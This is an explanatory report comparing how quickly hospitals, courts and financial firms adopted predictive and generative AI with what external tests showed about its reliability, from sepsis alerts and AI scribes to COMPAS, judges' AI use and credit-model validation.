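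Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently. The Michigan team used clinical criteria from federal health agencies. One of its members said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are too imprecise about when sepsis begins. A model can be good at predicting which patients will be billed for sepsis and still be poor at warning a nurse in time.

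Before the study appeared, nurses at Michigan had reported getting too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in response in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. The pandemic had brought in unusually sick patients, which may partly explain the number of alerts. Michigan later resumed alerts from the original model, then moved to a new version in November 2024.

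### Why the model did worse than promised

A larger study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and mid-2022 supported the Michigan result, but found that the model did better at some hospitals. The AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two hospitals with the weakest results, compared with 4% to 5% at the two with the strongest. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients, which would make the model least helpful in the hospitals that see the most sepsis.

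Another Michigan study found that Epic's original sepsis model scored lower when judged only on its early predictions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* reports that the model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. The score fell to 62% when they used only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection. These appear to be AUC scores written as percentages, so 53% is close to chance.

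The reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so the model was partly predicting from the doctor's own suspicion. This can raise the model's score in a retrospective test without giving the doctor any new information. A hospital that looked only at the headline AUC would not have seen the problem.

Epic's reported results were sometimes closer to what external studies found. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 external studies of the company's predictive tools. The table compares the pooled results with Epic's figures.

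| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in external studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration (transfer to intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model did about as well as Epic said, and the readmission model came close. Results varied widely between hospitals for every model in the table, and some averages rest on only two or three studies. A buyer therefore could not assume that the supplier's figures were right or that they were wrong.

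A weak model can still help if the hospital builds a good process around it. In 2022, Tarabichi and colleagues published a randomized trial of the original sepsis model in a Cleveland emergency department, where both doctors and pharmacists received its alerts. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial had about 600 patients at one site, too few to determine whether the model saves lives, but unlike an AUC, it measured how the alerts affected care.

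### The second version

Epic began work on a replacement for its sepsis model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study was published, and released it in August 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. The new version uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital adjust the model with its own past data.

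The first external test of version 2 across several health systems came in February 2026, three and a half years after its release. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four systems, including Michigan. Version 2's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the company's own figures. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and version 2 had a higher AUC at every site.

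Even so, most of its alarms are false. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

The 60% figure also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model caught. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's early scores are unreliable. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

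The result also depends on what the test measures. The AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 come from counting a high score at any point before sepsis began as a correct prediction. But a nurse sees one score at a time and must decide whether to act now. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for predicting sepsis within the next four hours from a single score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a much wider gap for version 2, with AUCs of 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

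According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, so hundreds of hospitals had again adopted a model before anyone published an external test across several health systems. More than 100 health care organizations were still running the original. Many may not have known how poorly it had performed elsewhere, or may have lacked the staff to manage a change. Wong and colleagues would ideally have tested both versions silently, without showing staff any alerts, but the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care, which made it harder to find out what would happen without them.

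### AI scribes

Generative AI spread through hospitals much faster. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI inside the EHR in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year. In 2025, 61% used it, more than the two groups combined. Richwine and colleagues also report a figure of 77%, which includes tools outside the EHR. They say use more than doubled in a year, but they are comparing this broader figure with the narrower one from 2024. On the same measure, use nearly doubled. They note that even this was faster than the adoption of EHRs themselves, which the federal government had supported with large payments.

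AI scribes account for much of the growth. A scribe records and transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient, then drafts a structured note for the doctor to correct and sign. In the 2025 survey, 73% of hospitals said they used one. The figure does not show how many doctors at each hospital used the scribe, or how often.

Individual health systems also moved quickly. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes to Alleviate the Burden of Clinical Documentation* (Tierney et al., 2024) describes a rollout at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California in which 3,442 doctors used an AI scribe in more than 300,000 visits over ten weeks. Reviewers gave a sample of 35 notes an average of 48 points out of 50 for quality. But the scribe sometimes invented facts. In one case, a doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate examination and the note recorded that it had taken place. In another, a patient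 had problems with their hands, feet and mouth, and the note recorded a diagnosis of hand, foot and mouth disease.

Both errors look plausible, so a tired doctor could easily sign a note containing either one. A sample of 35 notes can show that most drafts are good, but it is too small to rule out rare mistakes. If one note in 100 contained a dangerous error, a sample of that size would most likely include none.

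Two randomized trials appeared in the journal *NEJM AI* in late 2025, after the hospital survey had closed. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors at UCLA Health to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of writing notes for two months. Doctors assigned to Nabla reduced their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. For those assigned to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the difference was 1.7%, too small to distinguish from chance. Both scribe groups used the software in only about three visits in ten, which probably diluted the effect. Their survey answers suggested modest improvements in burnout. They also reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies, and the trial recorded one mild safety event.

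The other trial, by Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin, had 66 clinicians and lasted 24 weeks. Groups started using an AI scribe at different times, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Scores for exhaustion and detachment from work, a standard measure of burnout, improved significantly, and clinicians saved roughly half an hour of documentation a day. Professional fulfillment rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance.

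These trials give reasonable evidence that scribes help doctors, although the time saved depends on the product and may be small. Doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so enthusiasm for the new tool may have influenced the burnout scores. The trials were also too small and short to measure whether mistakes in notes harm patients. A wrong allergy or dose, for example, can stay in a chart for years and mislead a doctor who never heard the original conversation. The reliability gap for scribes is therefore still largely unknown, even though almost three-quarters of hospitals have them.

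### Language models that give clinical advice

AI scribes are meant to record what was said, but language models can also suggest what to do, and hospital surveys cannot yet show how common that use is. Richwine and colleagues found that 54% of hospitals used AI for clinical decision support in 2025, but that category includes older predictive models. Another 2025 figure, that 32% of hospitals used chatbots that talk to patients, includes bots that answer questions about parking as well as symptoms.

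Most published tests of medical language models have not resembled this work. The *State of Clinical AI Report*, which the ARISE network of Stanford and Harvard researchers published in January 2026, cites a review of more than 500 studies. Nearly half had tested models on questions like those in medical exams, and only 5% had used data from real patient care. Exam questions typically supply the relevant facts and have one right answer, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide which facts matter and may need to take several actions, any of which could be harmful.

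NOHARM, a benchmark from researchers in the same network, comes closer. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) uses 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Specialists rated more than 4,000 possible actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, for how much each would help or harm the patient. A model could fail by recommending something dangerous or by leaving out something the patient needed.

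The paper tested 31 models. Their advice carried a risk of severe harm in up to 22% of cases, depending on the model. About three-quarters of the errors were omissions, which are hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. The best models nevertheless gave safer advice than the generalist physicians who took the same test. Scores on general AI and medical knowledge benchmarks predicted safety only moderately well, so a hospital could not rely on those scores alone to choose a safe model.

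These results give a doctor working alone a decent reason to consult one of the better models, but they are weaker evidence about hospital use. The models worked from written cases, without a patient who might misunderstand a question, and the test did not measure how doctors use the advice, including how often they defer to it when it is wrong. The test also covered only models from 2025 and earlier. Newer models may be considerably safer, but a hospital would need those models' NOHARM scores, and preferably a trial, to know by how much.

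### Breast screening, where the trials came first

AI-supported breast screening followed a different order. In Sweden and many other European countries, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to this method or to one in which AI first scored each image for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images, and two read the high-risk ones. The software also marked suspicious areas.

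The first results came out in 2023, and a fuller analysis followed in 2025. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method. The share of women called back unnecessarily hardly changed, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, since some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include many that the earlier screening missed. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse by this measure, which it did, but not to show whether fewer women die.

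Eisemann and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in ordinary practice. They followed more than 460,000 women in Germany's screening program, where radiologists could choose whether to use AI. Those who used it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not. Because the radiologists chose, the groups may have differed in other ways, so the randomized Swedish result is stronger evidence.

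Few hospital uses of AI have evidence this strong, yet screening programs did not rush to adopt it. Some clinics in Sweden and elsewhere began using it, but in February 2025 the British government responded to the early results by announcing another trial, with nearly 700,000 women. Waiting was defensible then, because the interval-cancer results were still a year away. In the United States, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025, fewer than used an AI scribe. That figure covers every kind of scan and does not measure how many used AI for mammograms. American radiologists also usually read mammograms alone, so MASAI's largest saving, fewer second readings, does not apply there.

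### The evidence that persuades buyers

If hospitals first adopted the AI tools with the best evidence of benefit to patients, AI for breast screening would have spread before AI scribes, and Epic's first sepsis model might not have spread at all. The comparison between screening and scribes is imperfect because a European screening program decides for a whole population, while an American hospital can buy a scribe for a few clinics. Still, a scribe's benefits are much quicker to see. A doctor who tries one can read the draft note within minutes of the visit and notice the same evening whether there is less typing to do. Counting interval cancers takes years, and the women who benefit from AI screening never learn that a radiologist alone would have missed their cancer.

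This kind of quick feedback is evidence mainly about convenience, and it can't reveal a rare error in a note. Richwine and colleagues suggest that hospitals saw AI scribes as less risky and could install them without the well-organized patient data that predictive models need. Small rural hospitals with critical access status were about eight percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but they were not significantly behind in using generative AI.

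Sepsis alerts fit this explanation less well. Their false alarms were obvious to the nurses and doctors who received them, and STAT reports that doctors began ignoring the alerts and some hospitals turned them off. But nurses and doctors usually hadn't bought the model. Wong and colleagues note that several rival sepsis models have generally reported better performance than Epic's second version, which hundreds of hospitals use. A hospital that already runs Epic's software may find it easier to adopt a somewhat less accurate model that works inside that software than a better one that doesn't.

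Hospitals that partly checked their predictive models seem to have adopted generative AI sooner than those that checked them thoroughly or not at all. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that used generative AI in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. After adjusting for other differences, hospitals that tested most of their predictive models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them after installation were 12 percentage points less likely to be early adopters than hospitals that did only one of these things. Hospitals that did none of them were also less likely to be early adopters. The early adopters often had enough expertise to install the technology but were less thorough in checking it.

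## How fast have courts deployed AI, and what have tests of it shown?

For decades, many courts have used predictive AI to estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some judges and their staff have also used generative AI for research and drafting. Researchers have tested the risk scores many times, so their modest accuracy is fairly well known. There is far less evidence on how well generative AI does a judge's work, though few judges depend on it so far.

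### What goes into a risk score

Risk scoring in criminal justice predates computers. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied the records of 3,000 men paroled in Illinois and gave each man points for favorable facts, such as a steady job. State parole officials were using such scores by the 1930s.

Some current tools are hardly more complicated. The foundation now called Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment for pretrial release decisions. It assigns points based on nine facts, including the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, and any earlier convictions and missed court dates. A clerk could add up the points on paper to get one score for missing court and another for a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, plus a warning flag for violence.

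COMPAS, from Northpointe (now Equivant), is less transparent because the company keeps the exact weights secret. Staff use records and an interview to complete a 137-item questionnaire that includes whether the defendant's parents ever went to prison. The company says that its main reoffending score, which runs from 1 to 10, uses only six inputs and that the other answers help staff plan supervision and treatment. Race is not an input.

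There is no complete count of the places that use such tools. In a 2019 survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, which campaigns for bail reform, about two-thirds of the counties that answered used one before trial. Probation and parole agencies use them widely too. Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing if they receive written warnings about its limits and the score does not determine the sentence.

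Adoption sometimes came well before published evidence. New York State began a pilot of COMPAS for people on probation in 2001 and had extended it to almost every probation department outside New York City by 2010. The state published its first thorough evaluation in 2012. That study found the tool 71% accurate but did not examine whether it worked equally well for different races.

### How well the scores predict

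Risk scores typically have an AUC between 0.6 and 0.75. A study of the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky found an AUC of about 0.65, and COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.70 on data from Florida. These are close to the 0.63 of Epic's first sepsis model in the Michigan study. A court may still get some use from such a score because it separates groups with quite different rates of rearrest, but it is much less informative about any one person.

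In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared COMPAS with people who had no legal training. They paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of defendants and predict who would be arrested again within two years. The descriptions gave seven facts, such as age, sex and criminal record. Participants worked in groups of 20, and the majority view in each group was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants. A simple formula that used only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well.

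The experiment undermined the idea that a long questionnaire and a secret formula add much accuracy. It was weaker evidence that people can replace the formula, because participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results, but when they withheld this feedback, people did worse than the algorithms.

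Even a mediocre risk score can also do better than a judge deciding alone. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past bail cases in New York City and estimated that following it could have cut the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% with no rise in missed court dates. This was a simulation with a model that no court was using, so it is better evidence for prediction in general than for any product on sale. Judges also often depart from the scores they see, so their decisions can be more or less accurate than the tool.

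### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. The table gives their results, with a medium or high score counted as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
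|---|---|---|
| Charged with a new crime within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not charged again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those charged again | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concentrated on the two middle rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black ones to have not been flagged. Northpointe relied on the last row, arguing that a given score meant roughly the same risk whatever the defendant's race, a property called calibration. In both groups, about six in ten flagged defendants reoffended.

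Both sides had their numbers right. In 2016 and 2017, Kleinberg's group and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova separately proved that a score generally cannot satisfy both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other. The only exception of practical interest is a score that predicts perfectly. Chouldechova's version follows from counting. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, S for sensitivity and PPV for positive predictive value. The share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly flagged must then be

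p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × S.

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 60% (it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend) and a positive predictive value of 60% (60% of the people it flags will reoffend) for two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 500 people will reoffend. The tool correctly flags 300 of them and wrongly flags 200 others, or 40% of the 500 non-reoffenders. In the other group, 300 people will reoffend. The tool correctly flags 180 of them and wrongly flags 120 others, or 17% of the 700 non-reoffenders. Nobody designed the tool to treat the groups differently, and these error rates differ only because more people reoffend in the first group.

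A court could close that gap by setting a higher threshold for one race, but it would then be treating two people with the same score differently because of their race. That would be legally risky and hard to defend to the person treated worse. Someone has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and a better algorithm would not remove that choice unless it were nearly perfect.

The proof also assumes that the reoffending figures are accurate. Courts know who was arrested or charged, but not who committed a crime. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behavior, part of the 12-point difference in the first row of the table comes from policing, and a score can look well calibrated while overstating the risk that Black defendants pose.

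The argument about race drew attention away from how often COMPAS was wrong about everyone. About four in ten of its flags were wrong for both racial groups. It did much worse at predicting violence, as only 20% of the people it marked as likely to commit a violent crime were later charged with one. A wrong flag does very little harm if it leads to a text message about a court date, but someone kept in jail for months because of one can lose their job or home.

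### Where support for the scores fell away

The Pretrial Justice Institute had promoted risk scores as a fairer alternative to cash bail but withdrew its support in February 2020. That November, California voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment statewide. The bail industry and some civil rights groups campaigned against the measure, so the result reflected more than voters' views of the tools' accuracy. Counties could keep the tools they already had.

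Institutions seem to have abandoned AI tools less often than they have refused to expand their use. Police in Durham, England, did abandon one in 2020, a model that helped decide which suspects could enter a rehabilitation program instead of going to court. The force cited the resources needed to keep the model up to date. Many American courts still use risk scores and now have a fairly good idea of how often the scores are wrong.

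### Generative AI in judges' chambers

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on judges' use of generative AI. Its survey of US federal judges was apparently the first based on a random sample. In December 2025 the researchers emailed 502 of the 1,738 judges they had identified, and 112 answered. About 62% of respondents had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily.

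Judges used AI most often for legal research (30%), followed by document review (15.5%). Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and another 1.8% said they used it to make decisions. Judges preferred products from legal publishers to general chatbots. The most popular were Westlaw's AI research tools, which 38.4% of judges had used, though only six used them every day.

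With 112 answers, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and it does not account for the judges who did not reply. Those who did may have been unusually interested in AI or worried about it. If none of the other 390 used AI weekly or daily, the share of all the judges contacted who did would be 5%, compared with 22.4% of respondents. Only six appeals court judges responded, too few to support any conclusion about their courts.

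Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used a listed tool and then, two questions later, that they did not use AI in their work. They may have forgotten an occasional search or not thought of it as AI. The survey could also miss use by law clerks, the young lawyers who do much of a judge's research and drafting. Judges reported that someone else used AI for legal research in 39.8% of chambers, but some said they did not know what their staff did.

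Training and rules on AI were patchy. Jaitley and colleagues found that court administrations had offered no AI training to 45.5% of judges, and another 15.7% were unsure whether they had been offered any. A third of judges allowed their staff to use AI, a fifth formally banned it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

Interviews suggest that judges who are keener on AI are similarly cautious. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews in October and November 2025 with 13 judges chosen because they had adopted the technology early. Because of this selection, the fact that all 13 used AI doesn't show how common it is among judges. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, they mainly used it for tasks like planning events and drafting speeches. Some had AI draft opinions, but only after they had decided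 the case themselves. Several avoided it for legal research because checking the answers took as long as doing the research.

A few judges go much further. Bloomberg Law's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a coauthor of the survey, finished a 130-page ruling in the usual way and then, as an experiment, had an AI tool draft findings of fact for the same case. He estimated that with AI he could have issued a checked ruling in two months instead of ten. Another federal judge, Allison Goddard in California, uses AI for the first drafts of some orders. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that by March 2026 other judges were trying it for jury instructions and hearing questions, so the survey may already understate use.

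### Tests of legal research tools

Chatbots are known to invent cases, so legal publishers built their AI tools to prevent this. The tools search a database of real law and then write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Some vendors advertised the results as free of invented citations.

In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested that promise with about 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the rates ranged from 17% for Lexis+ AI to 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The rate for GPT-4, a general model without a legal database, was 43%. Some questions rested on false premises, to test whether the tools would accept them, so the rates are probably higher than a judge would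 meet in ordinary research.

The Westlaw product belongs to the family of tools that federal judges most often reported using in late 2025. Its software had changed by then, so the 33% figure does not measure what those judges were using.

Later evaluations are more favorable, though they mostly cover other products. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three specialist research tools and ChatGPT with practicing lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI systems scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. The comparison did not include Westlaw's or Lexis's tools. In a randomized trial published the same year, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students realistic legal tasks with and without AI. The AI tools were Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database, and OpenAI's o1-preview, which did not. Both made the students faster and improved much of their work.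 Students who used Vincent AI made up about as few sources as students without AI, while those who used o1-preview made up more.

Newer models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a test that Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a court had since set aside. The cases they cited were real, so software that only checks whether a citation exists would have missed these mistakes.

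Harvey tested advocacy, but a judge has to weigh both sides. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested something closer to judging by giving GPT-4o an appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas sympathy had swayed the judges more than precedent. Whether that makes the model a better or worse judge depends on how much one values strict application of the rules over mercy. Unlike a false citation, such a decision often has no agreed right answer to score it against.

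### Two withdrawn rulings

In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings with errors that involved generative AI. One was Julien Neals in New Jersey, who had refused to dismiss a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. According to Grassley (2025), the Republican senator who questioned both judges, CorMedix's lawyers had pointed out that the ruling contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of cases it cited. Neals replied to Grassley that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Chambers policy already banned this, but Neals had told staff about the policy only orally.

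The other was Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who had temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who were never part of the case, attributed phrases to the law that it did not contain, and cited statements from four people who appeared nowhere in the record. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which the court published by mistake before anyone reviewed it.

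Wingate replaced the order within days, but the new version still cited a case that did not exist. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the later injunction and reassigned the case to another judge, citing "extraordinarily grave errors". The court faulted both the fabrications and misreadings of Supreme Court decisions. It did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

The New Jersey case is more of a problem for measuring adoption, because Neals, if asked, could have said in good faith that nobody in his chambers used AI. A fifth of judges in the survey had a similar ban, and some of their interns may also have ignored it.

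### Counting fabricated citations

Most invented cases reach courts in filings from lawyers and from people who represent themselves. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025. By October 10, 2026, it was 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve lawyers.

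The count tripled in less than ten months, but nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write, so the count doesn't show whether AI became more error-prone. The number of AI-assisted filings is certainly growing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes research that found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. This estimate is uncertain, because one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings.

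If AI-assisted filings also tripled, the error rate would not have changed. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake cases, which raises the count even if the filings are no different. But the database misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that a court chose not to mention. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it did not systematically track the action judges take over such filings, so there is no official figure to use instead.

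The database's entries from April 2026 list specialist tools, CoCounsel and Lexis products, as the source of invented cases, but don't show how many correct answers the same products gave. The database also includes a few judges. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI.

### How far courts depend on generative AI

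The reliability gap is small when a judge asks a research tool for leads and then reads the cases, because the tool only has to save time on average and a wrong lead wastes a few minutes. A judge who signs an AI draft without checking it faces a large gap, since a ruling can take away someone's home or freedom and even one invented case is unacceptable. The survey found far more judges near the first kind of use than the second. Federal courts as a whole have therefore moved less far ahead of the evidence than one would conclude from the 62% figure or the publicity about withdrawn rulings.

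Most judges' caution with AI is only limited reassurance. Clerks and interns are the people most likely to put AI text into a draft, and judges know least about what they do. A single judge who uses AI heavily can also produce a bad ruling, and other judges' caution doesn't protect the parties in that judge's cases.

Some courts abroad have made AI a more official part of their work. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) reports that judges in England and Wales now have Microsoft's Copilot on their own platform, though this does not show how many use it. HMCTS, the agency that runs those courts, promises in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) to expand only tools that have shown clear benefits and to leave final decisions to judges.

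Brazil's courts, which face tens of millions of pending cases, have gone further. The National Council of Justice counted 140 AI projects in them in 2023, and in December 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court introduced MARIA, a generative system that drafts summaries and case reports for its staff. In China, a court in Shenzhen launched a language-model system in 2024 that assists with 85 steps, from accepting a case to drafting the judgment. China's highest court had ruled in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide cases. Officials in both countries have said more about speed and volume than about error rates, so outsiders cannot judge how far the use of AI has outpaced evidence of its reliability in the courts that may depend on it most.

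Estonia never had a "robot judge", though it is often cited as having one. A 2019 magazine article reported that the government was designing an AI to decide small claims, and the story spread around the world. In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that such a project had ever existed. Estonian courts did adopt software that transcribes hearings.

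## How fast have financial firms deployed AI, and what have tests of it shown?

Lenders and card companies used predictive AI long before chatbots existed. Fair Isaac, now FICO, introduced its general credit score in 1989, and from 1992 banks could buy Falcon, a neural network that searched card payments for signs of fraud. Financial firms can often easily check whether such a model was right, which is much harder for hospitals and courts. Generative AI came later and has done poorly in some of the tests that most resemble bankers' work.

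The older kind of AI was still very common two years ago. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms that the bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another British regulator. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees into one prediction, accounted for 32% of uses of AI. A third of the firms used AI to detect fraud.

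### Why fraud and credit models are easier to test

A large card issuer handles millions of payments a day, and customers usually report a charge they don't recognize within weeks. When a fraud model blocks a payment, the bank can text the customer to ask whether it was genuine, so the bank learns about false alarms as well as missed fraud. The bank or the merchant normally bears the loss from fraud, so someone at the firm will see the cost if the model gets worse.

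Most fraud alerts can still be wrong. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the fraud but also 0.5% of genuine payments. Out of a million payments, it correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 4,995, so only about 14% of its alerts are right (its positive predictive value). Epic's first sepsis model had a similar positive predictive value, but a false fraud alert may delay a customer by only a few seconds.

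Credit scores take longer to test, because a borrower may not default for a year or more, and they aren't especially accurate either. Tobias Berg and colleagues (2020) studied more than 250,000 purchases from a German online furniture store that let customers pay after delivery. A credit bureau's score had an AUC of 0.68 for predicting who would fail to pay. Simple facts about the customer's website visit, such as device type and time of day, did about as well (0.70), and combining the two raised the AUC to 0.74.

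The credit score was no better at ranking people than COMPAS, the court risk score, which has an AUC of about 0.70. But a lender can use a less accurate score than a court can, because it makes thousands of loans, charges enough interest to cover the defaults it expects, and loses little if it is wrong about one borrower. A court can't make up for jailing someone by mistake by being right about other people. The reliability gap in consumer lending is small mainly because lenders can tolerate a lot of errors, though someone wrongly refused a mortgage might want a more accurate score.

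### The mistakes that firms cannot see

If a lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, it will find out which of the 6,000 default but not how many of the other 4,000 would have repaid, so it cannot calculate what share of its rejections were correct. This can also affect the lender's next model, because people like those it rejected are missing from the training records.

Lenders can partly make up for this missing data by checking how rejected applicants handled loans from other companies, or by estimating the outcomes statistically. A more reliable method is to approve a small random sample of applicants who fall below the cutoff, but the lender has to pay for the extra defaults. Banks get even less feedback on models used to detect money laundering, because they report suspicious customers to the authorities and seldom hear whether a crime took place.

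Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) argue in *BankerToolBench*, a paper on AI in investment banking, that finance has tended to automate work once systems had proved reliable, and they give high-frequency trading as an example. Trading models produce profits or losses quickly, so a firm can start an algorithm with small sums and add money as it succeeds. Even so, in 2012 Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after its staff failed to install new code on one of eight servers. This was ordinary software, and testing the trading strategy would not have revealed the mistake.

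Good results in normal times are also weak evidence of how a system will perform in a crisis. The United States had no recession between June 2009 and February 2020, so a credit model built on data from those years could have been trained on millions of loans without any data from a recession. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* identifies two further problems with testing AI on historical prices. A model may have learned during training what happened after the date it is supposed to be predicting from, which makes it look better than it is. Prices also adjust as investors adopt AI, so the pattern that the system exploited may disappear. The paper's answer is to test systems on companies' earnings announcements as they come out.

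### Model risk management

Banks have a formal process for finding such weaknesses, called model risk management. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued guidance on this process for the banks they oversee. Insurers, asset managers and financial technology companies also based their own rules on the guidance, according to the compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026).

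A bank first makes an inventory of its models, recording what each one is for, who is responsible for it and any limits on its use. The inventory matters because nobody can check a model that the risk department doesn't know about. The developers then document how each model works and test it.

The next step is independent validation. People who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval examine its data and assumptions and compare its predictions with what happened. The standard in the 2011 guidance was "effective challenge", which means the reviewers need enough expertise to find faults and enough authority to get them fixed.

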